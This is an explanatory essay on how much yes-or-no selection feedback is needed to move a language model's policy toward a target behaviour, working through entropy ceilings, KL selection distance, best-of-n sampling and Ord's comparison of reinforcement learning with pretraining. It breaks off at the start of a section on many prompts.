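# How much selection feedback is needed to steer a learned policy toward a target behaviour

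## Policies, feedback and the ways of counting bits

In selection feedback, a judge accepts or rejects something a system has done, without correcting it, explaining the fault or demonstrating a better way. The judge may be a person or a program. Developers use this kind of feedback to change how language models behave. Natural selection has much the same form, since some organisms leave offspring and others do not. How much feedback a system needs is partly a question for information theory, the mathematics of how much we can learn about one thing from another.

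Suppose a language model gives the wanted answer to some question once in 1,024 attempts, and we want it to give that answer every time. A judge reads each attempt and replies only yes or no. The amount of feedback needed can correctly be given as 10, about 11.4 or 1,024, depending on what we count.

### Policies, judges and training methods

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible output or action in each situation. Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, write it as a function of everything that has happened so far. In a language model, the rule is a neural network that takes the text so far and gives the probability of each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The starting policy is the policy before the feedback under discussion arrives. The target behaviour is whatever the judge would accept, even if the judge could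 not produce it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, designed their method for tasks where people can recognise the right behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it.

A verdict is one binary judgement of one attempt. The pass rate, written p, is the probability that one attempt by the policy earns a positive verdict. In the opening case, p is 1/1,024. The pass rate depends on both the judge and the policy, so a stricter judge lowers it even if the policy stays the same. Some systems instead use comparisons, in which the judge sees two attempts and picks the better one. Christiano and colleagues also let people call two video clips equally good or say that they could not compare them.

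Language models are first pretrained, which means an optimisation procedure adjusts the network to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The text supplies the right continuation at every position, so the model can learn from every token. Supervised fine-tuning continues this training on written examples of the wanted output. The model again learns from every token, including the many that have nothing to do with what makes the example good.

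A policy gradient method makes a model's rewarded attempts more likely and its unrewarded ones less likely. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) compares its formula with that of supervised fine-tuning, and the two are close. Both add up, token by token, the adjustments to the network that would make the text more probable. The policy gradient takes this sum over text the model has written and multiplies it by the reward. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, a rejected attempt contributes nothing. Practical methods usually subtract the average reward first, so that rejection makes that attempt less likely.

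People are too slow to judge every attempt in a long training run, so a second network, called a reward model, learns from examples of their judgements and then scores further attempts in their place. In the version by Christiano and colleagues, the model gives each clip of behaviour a score, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted odds that a person would prefer one clip to the other. Equal scores mean even odds, and each extra point of difference multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7. With a reward model, the policy can make far more attempts than people judge.

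### Entropy, mutual information and divergence

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. When the answers are not equally likely, the rarer one carries more. An outcome of probability q carries log₂(1/q) bits when it occurs: 10 bits for a one-in-1,024 event, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and almost nothing for an event that everyone expected. Entropy is the average of this quantity over the possible outcomes. For a verdict that comes out positive with probability p, it is

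H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This reaches its maximum, 1 bit, when p is one half, and falls to zero when the policy always passes or always fails.

Entropy measures how unpredictable a reply is, which is not yet how much it tells anyone about the target. A judge who tossed a coin would give replies with a full bit of entropy and no bearing on anything. The quantity that handles this is mutual information. Between a verdict V and a target T it is

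I(T; V) = H(V) − H(V | T),

the uncertainty about the verdict, less whatever uncertainty would remain for someone who already knew the target. For a perfectly consistent judge nothing remains, and the whole entropy of the verdict is information about the target. For the coin-tosser everything remains and the difference is zero. Mutual information is symmetrical, so it is also the average amount by which seeing the verdict reduces uncertainty about the target.

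The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes:

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(y) log₂ [Q(y) / P(y)].

The divergence of Q from P is the average, over outcomes y drawn from Q, of the logarithm of Q(y)/P(y). It is zero only when the two distributions are the same, and infinite if Q sometimes produces an outcome that P never produces. Language models ordinarily give every string of tokens some probability, so for them the divergence is finite, but it can still be so large that the first success would take longer than a human lifetime.

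### Four quantities

Feedback information is the number of bits the verdicts carry to the learner about the target, measured as the mutual information between the target and all the verdicts together. Morris and colleagues put the useful information from k attempts at one prompt at k·H(R) bits, where R is the reward. This is at most k bits when the reward is binary. Any such figure is best read as a ceiling because, as Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) warns, a model may not make optimal use of the information it receives. The figure also depends on how the target is defined. Lu and colleagues point out that the number of bits needed to identify a complex environment completely is typically infinite or exceedingly large, so they have the learner pursue a more modest target.

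Selection distance is how far the distribution of outputs has moved from the starting policy, measured in bits by the Kullback-Leibler divergence D(trained‖starting). It depends only on behaviour, so two training runs that start from the same policy and end with the same output probabilities have covered the same selection distance, whatever feedback the judge gave.

Feedback information measures how much the evidence changes what is known about the target, while selection distance measures how much two policies differ in what they do. The two quantities are easy to confuse because they share a formula and a unit. Mutual information is itself an average Kullback-Leibler divergence, as Lu and colleagues show.

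The size of the change is the number of bits needed to store the difference between the starting model and the trained one. The crudest way to find it is to count the altered numbers and multiply by the bits each takes up. Morris and colleagues trained an adapter (a small set of extra numbers that training adjusts while the original network stays fixed) made of 13 numbers at 16 bits each, or 208 bits. Storage space is again only an upper limit, since training may leave much of it unused. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) therefore distinguishes how much an adapter could hold from how much ordinary training stores in it. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) defines the size more abstractly, as the length of the shortest program that achieves a given performance on a task when the pretrained model is available. Any working program gives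 an upper limit on that length, since a shorter one may exist.

The size of the change and the selection distance can come apart completely. Reorder the units in a hidden layer of a network, along with their connections, and a great many stored numbers change while the outputs stay exactly as they were. In the other direction, an alteration to one well-placed number can transform the behaviour. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, treats the relation between weights and behaviour as an exchange rate and calls it leverage: how many times more an update moves the output probabilities, in Kullback-Leibler divergence, than a random update of the same size. (Size there means the length of the change in the weights, not the bits needed to store it.)

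The number of attempts is the simplest of the four counts, and usually the one that determines the monetary cost. An attempt takes as much computation or time when its verdict is certain in advance as when the verdict provides a full bit of information.

### The one-in-1,024 case worked through

Many policies would pass every time, including one that always repeats a single accepted answer. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that the closest of these to the starting policy is the starting policy with every rejected output removed and the probabilities of the accepted outputs scaled up proportionally to sum to 1. Its distance from the starting policy, the selection distance, is −log p. In the opening case, each accepted output becomes 1,024 times as likely, so the selection distance is log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits (6.93 in the natural logarithms Dymetman uses). Other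 policies that always pass are farther away. If the judge accepts four wordings of the answer, each with a starting probability of 1/4,096, a policy that always gives the same one lies 12 bits away.

The first success takes 1/p = 1,024 attempts on average, but the number varies widely. The first 1,024 attempts all fail 37 per cent of the time, and the model has to make about 3,070 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success.

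The feedback information is H(1/1,024), or about 0.011 bits per verdict on average, so 1,024 verdicts carry about 11.4 bits. The one acceptance carries 10 of those bits, and the 1,023 rejections carry the other 1.4, at about 0.0014 bits each.

The 11.4 is close to 10 because, for any small pass rate p, the average wait multiplied by the entropy per verdict is about log₂(1/p) + 1.4. This agreement fails at higher pass rates. A policy that passes half the time is only 1 bit from certain success, but its average wait of two attempts yields 2 bits. The agreement also fails if the judge continues after the learner has recorded the only acceptable answer, because each further verdict requires another attempt but may add nothing to what the learner knows about the target.

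A learner that can freely choose its yes-or-no questions needs only ten to pick out one of 1,024 equally likely answers, because each question can halve the list. If a judge only accepts or rejects complete answers, each rejection rules out just one candidate. Yueksel (2026), in *Verification with Transfer*, shows that being sure of a k-bit answer then takes 2ᵏ − 1 checks when all candidates are equally likely. For 10 bits that is 1,023, since the last remaining candidate needs no check. However, an accepted answer is itself the thing wanted, so Yueksel argues that an exact check is worth more than the one bit it can transmit.

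That compensation is most useful to someone who needs the answer only once. A trainer who wants a model that always gives the answer still has to change the model. The pass rate does not determine the size of that change, which depends on how the network stores its behaviour and which parameters the trainer allows to change.

### What a figure in bits leaves open

A report that a system took 900 bits to learn a behaviour could mean at least four things, which differ greatly in what they imply about how hard the behaviour was to teach. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), for example, used the phrase "900 bits of feedback" for a simulated backflip that DeepMind (2017) described as taking around 900 pieces of feedback. If the 900 are verdicts, they could provide up to 900 bits about a policy that passes half the time, but only about 10 bits about the model in the opening case.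 If they are bits of selection distance, the starting policy would have succeeded once in 2^900 attempts, a number with 271 digits. If they are the size of a stored change, the change would fit into about 56 numbers of 16 bits each. If they are attempts, the model in the opening case would have a 42 per cent chance of no success at all.

The first question is how much feedback, counted in verdicts and in attempts, is enough to move a given starting policy to a given target behaviour. The second is where the resulting competence comes from. The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), which its author labels speculative, connects the two. A reward of perhaps one bit, at the end of an attempt that can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, seems far too little to account for what such training achieves. The essay proposes that these few bits bear directly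 on success at the task, and that pretraining has already supplied nearly everything else. If that is right, selection should work well where the target lies a few bits from the starting policy and badly where the learner has to acquire almost everything, as in learning a language from nothing.

It can be hard to say, even in principle, whether an ability was "already there". In the opening case it was, since the model gave the wanted answer before anyone judged it. But a task might have twenty steps, each of which the starting policy gets right half the time, independently of the others. The policy would then complete the whole task about once in a million attempts. Someone who watched a thousand attempts would very probably conclude that it could not do the task, unless they looked at the steps individually and concluded that it only had to learn to be consistent.

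## How much information one verdict can carry

A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, and it reaches that limit only when acceptance and rejection were equally likely beforehand. Most claims that selection feedback provides too little information to teach a model much start from this limit.

### The entropy ceiling

The information in a verdict, H(V) − H(V | T), cannot exceed H(V), because the entropy H(V | T) cannot be negative. For a policy with pass rate p, this upper limit is H(p). Its slope, log₂((1 − p)/p), is positive below p = 0.5 and negative above it, so the limit is highest at p = 0.5.

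| Pass rate p | Average bits per verdict, H(p) | Bits from an acceptance | Bits from a rejection | Verdicts needed per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.469 | 3.32 | 0.152 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 6.64 | 0.0145 | 12.4 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0015 | 13.29 | 0.00014 | 679 |

The same figures hold, with acceptance and rejection swapped, for a policy that fails with probability p. At the bottom of the table, the information received also varies widely around the average. If a policy passes once in 10,000 attempts, a thousand verdicts include no acceptance about nine times in ten, and together they then carry about 0.14 bits. In the remaining tenth of cases, a single acceptance carries about 13 bits.

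The limit on information per verdict sets a minimum number of verdicts. A learner needs 20 bits to identify one of about a million equally likely targets, so it needs at least 20 verdicts on average. If the pass rate stayed at 0.01 throughout, the learner would need about 250.

A verdict often carries less than H(p) bits, because the learner also sees the attempt and may be able to predict the verdict from it. Suppose a policy passes half the time, but the learner is already 99 per cent sure whether each attempt is right. Each verdict then carries about 0.08 bits, rather than the one bit that the pass rate alone would allow.

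A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information about the target, even though training turns it into adjustments to millions or billions of parameters. Once the attempt is fixed, the verdict is the only part of the calculation that depends on what the judge knows, so there are just two possible adjustments, one for yes and one for no. The general rule, which information theorists call the data-processing inequality, is that the result of a calculation on a set of data can't contain more information about the target than the data did.

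### Judges who make mistakes

If a judge gives the wrong verdict at random with probability e, regardless of the attempt, even someone who knows the target has H(e) bits of uncertainty about the verdict. A verdict can therefore carry at most 1 − H(e) bits. This maximum is 0.71 bits at an error rate of 5 per cent, 0.5 at 11 per cent, 0.19 at 25 per cent, and zero at 50 per cent, where the verdict is equivalent to a coin toss.

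These figures are for a pass rate of one half. When success is rarer, the same error rate removes a larger share of the information. At a pass rate of 0.01, an error rate of 5 per cent cuts the information per verdict from 0.081 bits to 0.037, because 84 per cent of the acceptances are mistakes. A trainer could ask several judges about each attempt and take the majority view, but this uses more verdicts per attempt.

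The formula covers only random errors. If a judge always prefers longer answers, anyone who knows this can predict the verdicts, yet each verdict can still carry a full bit. Part of that information is about length, and the learner cannot tell which part. Automatic checkers can have systematic biases too. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* mentions attempts that fail because the model called one tool incorrectly or forgot to put its answer in the required box. A learner could easily mistake the information about formatting in such a rejection for information about mathematics.

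### Finer scores and verdicts on single steps

A score with m possible values can carry at most log₂ m bits. A whole-number mark from 0 to 10 can therefore carry up to 3.46 bits, but only if all eleven marks are equally likely. Toby Ord notes in his October 2025 Oxford AIGI essay that a score stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry up to 32 bits, but he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits.

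Unlike a verdict, a comparison can carry up to one bit however low the pass rate is. If a judge sees two independent attempts by the same policy in random order, each is equally likely to be the better one. However, the judge must be able to rank two failures, which a program that only checks final answers cannot do.

Verdicts on individual steps can make a much larger difference. In the twenty-step task from the end of the previous section, the policy gets each step right half the time. A judge who marks each step supplies 20 bits per attempt, nearly a million times as much as the roughly 0.00002 bits from one who sees only whether the whole task succeeded.

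Yingru Li has analysed this difference in terms of bandwidth. Lu (2025), in *Why is LoRA Effective in RL Fine-tuning*, summarises Li's result: when a policy gradient method multiplies its whole adjustment by a single number, the model can learn only about one bit from each attempt, and a larger model does not raise this limit. Lu gives the formal limit as log₂ B bits, with B defined as the batch size, which is hard to reconcile with the one-bit figure. For a batch of 1,024, log₂ B is 10 bits, which is too many if the limit applies to each attempt and far too few (about 0.01 bits per attempt) if it applies to the whole batch. The one-bit figure follows if B is instead the number of different values the multiplier can take, since a binary reward has two.

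If each step has its own multiplier, the ceiling in Li's analysis rises to H(r), the entropy of the rewards. This helps only if somebody rewards each step separately. When the only reward comes at the end, every step gets that same reward and H(r) is still at most one bit. In most reasoning tasks, nobody can say how good a single word was. *LLM RL variance* notes that per-token rewards would greatly help if anyone knew how to set them up for the tasks that matter.

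### Several attempts at the same problem

Training methods usually have the model try each problem several times. Morris and colleagues count up to k·H(R) bits from k attempts. Another way of counting gives an upper limit that grows only with the logarithm of k.

Suppose a problem has one correct final answer and the judge checks nothing else. If the model gives M different answers in k attempts, the judge either accepts every attempt that gave the correct answer or, if none did, rejects them all. The judge's replies can therefore form only M + 1 patterns, so they carry at most log₂(M + 1) bits. Since M is at most k, this is never more than log₂(k + 1). For 32 attempts the limit is about 5 bits, compared with 32 under the proportional rule.

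The true figure can be lower than either. If the model gives one answer in 16 of its 32 attempts and a second answer in the other 16, and one of the two must be right, the first verdict shows which one it is. The other 31 verdicts add no information, even though the pass rate is one half.

Both rules are valid upper limits, and the proportional one is close to the truth when successes are very rare or when the verdict on one attempt doesn't help predict the verdict on the next. As an example of rare successes, if 100,000 answers are equally likely to be correct and the model tries 32 different ones, an exact calculation and the proportional rule both give about 0.0058 bits, because the information from different attempts hardly overlaps. In the second case, a person who approves or rejects 32 unrelated jokes might well provide 32 bits about their sense of humour.

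For mathematics problems with a single checkable answer, the logarithmic rule is the right one whenever the model succeeds fairly often. For 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, the proportional rule gives 320,000 bits, while the logarithmic rule gives at most about 50,000. Both totals are tiny compared with a large model's weights. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* gives this kind of mismatch as the reason developers often adjust a far smaller set of numbers rather than all the weights.

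### Ord's comparison with pretraining

Ord compares how much a model can learn from each token it processes in pretraining with how much it can learn from each token it generates in reinforcement learning.

Ord's estimate for pretraining starts from the size of the vocabulary. GPT-3 has about 50,000 distinct tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000, so specifying one with no other knowledge takes about 16 bits. Some tokens are much more common than others, and a model that has learned the frequencies has only about 11 bits left to learn. The next token is fairly predictable when the model can also use the preceding text, and he puts the remaining information at about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining.

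Ord checks this figure against GPT-4, which he assumes has about 10¹² parameters (3 × 10¹³ bits of storage) and was trained on about 10¹³ tokens. That also comes to 3 bits per token, and he says he was surprised by how close the two figures are. The check is weak support because storage is only an upper limit on what a network has learned. Storing the same network's parameters at half the precision would give 1.5 bits per token.

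Ord estimates the information per token in reinforcement learning by dividing one verdict, which carries at most 1 bit, by the length of an attempt. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, used about 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME, an American mathematics competition, and its May 2025 version used about 23,000. One verdict per attempt therefore gives less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. The figure is lower for longer tasks. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, allowed OpenAI's o3 about 16 million tokens per task, including both those it read and those it wrote, and o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. Ord guesses that o3 wrote about a million tokens on each, which gives less than 1 bit per million tokens.

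These figures for reinforcement learning are between 30,000 and 3 million times lower than 3 bits per token. Ord summarises the gap as a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. Reinforcement learning does even worse per unit of computing time, because a model writes text more slowly than it reads it, as *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* notes.

Tasks have grown longer since Ord wrote that the length of task a model could complete half the time was doubling every seven months. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and by May METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours half the time. If the number of tokens a model writes grows in proportion to the length of the task, an attempt at a 16-hour task would take about 11 million tokens, and the ceiling would be about 1 bit per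 11 million tokens. Actual training attempts may well be shorter, since *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* mentions hundreds of thousands of tokens, which is still within Ord's range.

Ord infers that reinforcement learning will make models' abilities deep but narrow. It can take a system far beyond human ability at one task, as it did with DeepMind's game-playing programs, but those programs did not generalise. DeepMind had hoped that practice at one Atari game would help with others, but it usually hindered them. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody had in mind, so earlier GPT models had abilities that surprised the people who released them. Ord expects fewer such surprises as developers rely more on reinforcement learning.

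This prediction could be right without the bit count being the reason, because the number of bits it takes to convey a lesson doesn't determine how widely the lesson applies. The Atari programs trained on one game at a time, and that alone might account for their narrowness. A policy that got only a few bits of feedback per task, but trained on thousands of varied tasks, might learn something useful everywhere, such as checking its work.

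Ord does not treat his figures as decisive, since they are only upper limits. He also grants that some bits are more useful than others. Whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment matters very little.

Ord's follow-up, *How well does RL scale*, looks for the inefficiency in the performance of actual models. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining computation. Using published results for OpenAI's o1 and o3, and other estimates of the gain from extra computation at the time of use, Ord calculates that a similar gain from reinforcement learning would take about 1,000,000 times more. Epoch AI objects in *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) that the data on scaling reinforcement learning are thin. The reasoning also has a gap, because a low yield per token would make every gain take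 a lot of computation but would not by itself make each new gain take a million times as much as the last. The yield would also have to keep falling during training, as it does when attempts get longer or the remaining problems are ones the model nearly always fails.

### Pass rates on a logarithmic scale

Dwarkesh Patel's argument concerns the pass rate, whereas Ord's concerns the length of the attempt. A verdict can carry at least half a bit when the pass rate is between 0.11 and 0.89, which is 78 per cent of the linear scale from 0 to 1. But a model that guesses at random starts far below that range. If the answer is one token from a vocabulary of 100,000, a guess is right once in 100,000 attempts. If each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes about the same amount of computation, progress is better measured on a logarithmic scale. Going from 1/100,000 to 1 takes five tenfold improvements,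 and the range from 0.11 to 0.89 covers less than one of them, or 18 per cent of the whole. For a task that begins at one success in ten billion, it covers 9 per cent.

Outside that range, a verdict carries far less information than a worked example. At a pass rate of 1/100,000, seeing the right token provides 16.6 bits, while a verdict on a guess provides about 0.0002 bits.

Being shown the right answer always gives at least as much information, on average, as a verdict on an attempt, because anyone who knows the right answer can work out the verdict. If four answers have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, learning the right one gives 1.85 bits on average, and a verdict on an attempt drawn with those same probabilities gives 0.84. When there are only two possible answers, both kinds of feedback give the same amount. The verdict doesn't gain the advantage even when the model is right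 more than half the time. H(p) is then larger than log₂(1/p), the information in being shown an answer that had probability p, but this compares an average over both verdicts with a single outcome.

The logarithmic scale depends on the assumption about computation, which is open to doubt. Near the top of the range, it seems more natural to count proportional reductions in the error rate, so that going from 90 to 99 per cent takes as much work as going from 99 to 99.9. That would stretch the top of the scale, and much of the uninformative part would then lie above the informative region. The informative region would still be a small part of the whole, since a verdict on a policy that passes 99 per cent of the time carries only 0.08 bits. Ord makes the related point that many practical uses need success rates above 99 per cent, while a model that is already competent gives its trainers few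 failures to learn from.

Trainers should choose problems that the model solves about half the time, and replace them with harder ones as it improves. *Prompt replay* (2026) describes a method that reuses prompts that give a strong training signal. If no problems give a strong signal, the model has to get its first successes some other way. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* argues, as Patel does, that pretraining must first bring the pass rate up to a useful level. It also describes "mid-training", an intermediate stage where developers train the model on text resembling the behaviour they want, partly to raise the pass rate.

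In self-play, a system plays against a copy of itself. The pass rate stays near one half because the opponent improves at the same speed, so each game yields close to a full bit of information, even early in training. This works for contests, but the difficulty of a mathematics problem does not adjust to the learner's skill, so somebody has to supply easy problems for beginners.

### Achieved rates, usable bits and other sources of information

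Actual training methods fall short of the ceiling, and far short at low pass rates. *Prompt replay* derives a limit on how much one policy gradient update can improve the policy, for methods that subtract the average reward. The limit is proportional to the variance of the reward, p(1 − p). The derivation assumes that the size of the reward signal is independent of how sensitive the policy is to changes in its weights. Like the entropy, the variance peaks at a pass rate of one half, but it falls faster. At a pass rate of 0.0001, the entropy is 0.15 per cent of its maximum and the variance is 0.04 per cent of its maximum.

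GRPO, which *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes as the most common form of such training, compares each attempt with others at the same problem. If all of them fail, none is better than the average, so the rewards produce no update and the method discards any information in the rejections. With 32 attempts and a pass rate of 0.01, this happens 72 per cent of the time.

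When an attempt succeeds, GRPO gives every token the same credit. In a 3,000-token solution, the word "Let" gets as much credit as the step that decides the argument. The verdict provides one bit of information but doesn't identify the decisive step, so the learner has to find it by averaging over many attempts. *LLM RL variance* shows why this can be slow. The variance of the update includes one term for each token and one for each pair of tokens, of which a 3,000-token solution has about 4.5 million, so in the worst case the variance grows with the square of the length.

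These losses strengthen Ord's and Patel's case. Other considerations weaken it. The first is that a run can yield few bits per unit of computation and still yield as many as are needed. A run of 10,000 attempts at a million tokens each, with a pass rate of one half, yields at most 10,000 bits. It uses 10 billion tokens, a thousandth of the number Ord gives for GPT-4's pretraining, in which the model could have learned up to 30 trillion bits. The run therefore yields very few bits per token. But 10,000 bits is plenty if the wanted behaviour is only a few hundred bits from what the model already does. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* relies on this in its reply that a few bits achieve a lot when all of them concern the task.

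It is also unclear what counts as a bit when the learner has limited computing power. The answer to a multiplication problem follows from the question, so a reasoner with unlimited time would learn nothing from a verdict, while a real model may learn a great deal. Verdicts can also determine an answer completely and still leave a model unable to work it out. Yueksel starts from the premise that a learner cannot always use the information it receives, and measures the shortfall by the number of extra checks the learner has to make.

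The ceiling applies only to information available only from the judge, and it assumes that everything else in the attempt came from the policy. That assumption holds for a model that writes out a proof unaided, but a model that runs programs, reads error messages or searches files also takes in information from those sources. Suppose an agent has to enter a ten-digit code that never changes, and it usually finds the code in a file. The verdict carries well under one bit because success was likely, but the code carries 33 bits, and the agent typed it out in an attempt that was then rewarded. Training makes those digits more probable, and after enough repetitions the agent may enter the code without opening the file.

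## How far selection must move a policy, and how many attempts that takes

A learner that lacks k bits about the target needs at least k verdicts to be sure of reaching it, since each verdict carries at most one bit. Counting gives the same minimum. T yes-or-no verdicts can form 2ᵀ different sequences, and a learner with a fixed procedure arrives at one final policy for each. If there are 2ᵏ possible targets, and no policy satisfies two of them, then T must be at least k to cover them all. A learner with fewer verdicts can still succeed by luck, but with 15 verdicts on a 20-bit target, its chance is at most 1 in 32.

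The k bits count only information that the judge has and the learner can't work out alone. A password chosen at random from a list of a million has about 20 such bits, while the thousandth digit of pi has none because the learner could calculate it. The minimum number of verdicts also doesn't depend on the size of the network. If each policy would satisfy only 1 in 1,024 of the judges the learner might face, the learner needs at least 10 verdicts, whether its network has a thousand parameters or a trillion.

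### Guessing and comparing

A learner can need far more verdicts than this minimum. For example, a learner searching 1,024 numbered options can find the target with ten questions of the form "is it higher than this?", but it needs about 512 guesses on average if it can only ask "is it this one?"

Comparison only has this advantage if the judge and the learner share an ordering of the options. A policy also gets feedback only on the attempts it makes. When a judge accepts or rejects complete attempts, each verdict answers only "is it this one?" To give feedback more like an answer to "higher or lower?", the judge has to be able to tell which of two failed attempts came closer.

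The counting argument also applies to continuous targets. Suppose the target is the best setting of d numbers, and the learner knows only that it lies within a certain distance. Halving that distance shrinks the volume left to search by a factor of 2ᵈ, so it takes at least d comparisons. With 1,000 numbers, getting a thousand times closer takes about ten halvings, and so at least about 10,000 comparisons. Olivier Teytaud and Sylvain Gelly proved lower bounds of this kind for evolutionary search. Any method that only compares candidates can reduce its distance to the optimum by at most a constant factor per comparison, and that factor approaches 1 (no progress) as the number of dimensions grows.

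Common search methods do worse than the counting minimum. Random search draws λ points and keeps the best. For the functions that *Asymptotic convergence rates for averaging strategies* (2021) considers, the squared distance to the optimum falls no faster than λ^(−2/d), so halving the distance takes at least 2ᵈ times as many points. In 20 dimensions that is about a million times as many, while the counting minimum is 20 comparisons.

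Evolutionary algorithms that copy a string of bits with random mutations and keep the fitter strings fall between the two. *A New Method for Lower Bounds on the Running Time of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2011) gives a minimum number of evaluations that grows roughly as n log n for strings of n bits. For 1,000 bits and an average of one mutation per copy, its formula comes to about 8,000 evaluations, eight times the counting minimum. According to the paper, some other methods can beat this bound, including mutation that flips only a single bit. For example, if fitness is the number of correct bits, a learner can flip each position in turn and check whether the string improved, which takes 1,000 comparisons for 1,000 positions.

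These bounds also apply to policy gradient methods, which still rely on the verdicts for any information that only the judge has. If a billion weights had to take particular values that only the judge knew, it would take a billion comparisons to halve the distance to those values, and a billion more for each further halving. Training on a few thousand verdicts can therefore work only if a great many settings of the weights are acceptable, or if most of what matters is already in place in the starting model.

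### The distance to a higher pass rate

A starting policy with pass rate p is log₂(1/p) bits away from certain success. Training rarely reaches certain success, and a more general formula gives the distance from p to any higher pass rate q.

The judge divides the possible outputs into accepted and rejected ones. The divergence between the new policy and the old one then splits into three parts:

D(new‖old) = d(q‖p) + q·D(accepted) + (1 − q)·D(rejected).

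The last two parts measure how far the policy has rearranged the probabilities among the accepted outputs and among the rejected ones. Neither can be negative. The distance is therefore at least the first part, which is

d(q‖p) = q log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) log₂[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

A policy reaches this minimum if it raises the probabilities of all accepted outputs by one factor and lowers those of all rejected outputs by another. For p = 1/1,024 and q = 0.9, the first term is 0.9 × 9.85, or 8.86 bits, and the second is −0.33 bits, so the total is about 8.5 bits.

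| New pass rate, starting from 1/1,024 | Minimum selection distance in bits | Average attempts per success at the new rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 8.5 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 |

Selection distance is a poor guide to how long training will take. Raising a policy's success rate about tenfold, from one in 1,024 attempts to one in a hundred, covers only a fiftieth of a bit. Yet this is the slowest part of training, because successes are so rare at the start. The steps that cover the most distance come later, when successes are common.

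The mismatch between how far the policy moves and how many attempts that takes is even greater when selection is used to stop a rare behaviour. If a model does something forbidden in one reply out of 1,024, removing that behaviour moves the policy by only log₂(1024/1023), or 0.0014 bits, but the judge has to read about a thousand replies to see one example.

Many training methods subtract a penalty for distance from the starting policy, to stop the model from drifting into strange outputs that score well. Suppose success earns a reward of 1 and the penalty is b per bit of distance. Setting the slope of q − b·d(q‖p) to zero shows that the best policy multiplies the odds of success by 2^(1/b). If b is 0.1, the odds go up by a factor of 1,024, so a model that began at 1/1,024 should stop at a pass rate of about one half. The penalty causes this stall, though a trainer might blame the feedback.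 For the same model to reach 90 per cent, b would have to be below about 0.076.

### Choosing the best of n

Selection doesn't have to change the model at all. The simplest method, best-of-n, has the model make n attempts and returns the one with the highest score. The selection distance of this procedure is at most

log₂ n − ((n − 1)/n) log₂ e.

The formula above can be derived from each attempt's rank u, the fraction of the starting policy's outputs that it beats. A single attempt is equally likely to have any rank between 0 and 1, while the rank of the best of n attempts has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. This density is therefore how many times more likely best-of-n is than a single attempt to produce an output of rank u. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the attempts that best-of-n returns gives the formula. The result is exact if no two outputs ever tie, and an upper limit otherwise.

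Choosing the best of 4 attempts moves the policy 0.92 bits from its starting point, the best of 16 moves it 2.65 bits, and the best of 1,024 moves it 8.56 bits. When the number of attempts is large, each doubling adds about one bit, so moving the policy D bits takes roughly 2.7 × 2ᴰ attempts. Moving it 33 bits takes about 23 billion attempts for each answer.

A pass/fail judge produces many ties, so selection moves the policy less far than the formula's maximum. If each attempt has a probability p = 1/1,024 of being correct, best-of-n with n = 1,024 returns a correct answer 63 per cent of the time. The resulting policy is 5.4 bits from the starting policy, while the formula allows up to 8.56. Reaching 90 per cent takes 2,357 attempts.

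Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the model, so at a pass rate of 1 in 1,024, each answer takes 2,357 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success. Retraining on the successes lets each round of selection start where the last one ended. Suppose, optimistically, that training on each success doubles the pass rate. The first success then takes 1,024 attempts on average, the second 512, and so on down to 2, for a total of 2,046. After that the model always succeeds. The whole course of training would take fewer attempts than best-of-n needs for one answer at 90 per cent, but about half of them are needed to get the first success, before retraining can help.

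A judge who can rank failed attempts also removes the wait for a first success. Suppose that in each round the model makes 100 attempts, the judge picks the better 50, and retraining produces a policy that covers the better half of what the old one could do. Each round then moves the policy one bit, so 33 rounds and 3,300 attempts move it 33 bits. Moving it that far would take more than 8 billion attempts if the judge only recognised complete success.

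A set of 100 attempts will almost certainly include none from the best billionth of what the model could produce. To reach that level, the retrained model has to produce outputs better than any it has trained on, by learning what the better half of the attempts had in common. A model that only copied its 50 examples would never improve on the best of the first 100 attempts, which is typically about 6.6 bits into the upper tail. Repeated selection therefore needs a judge who can recognise partial progress and a model that generalises from it without losing the variety in its outputs.

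### Many prompts and one shared feature

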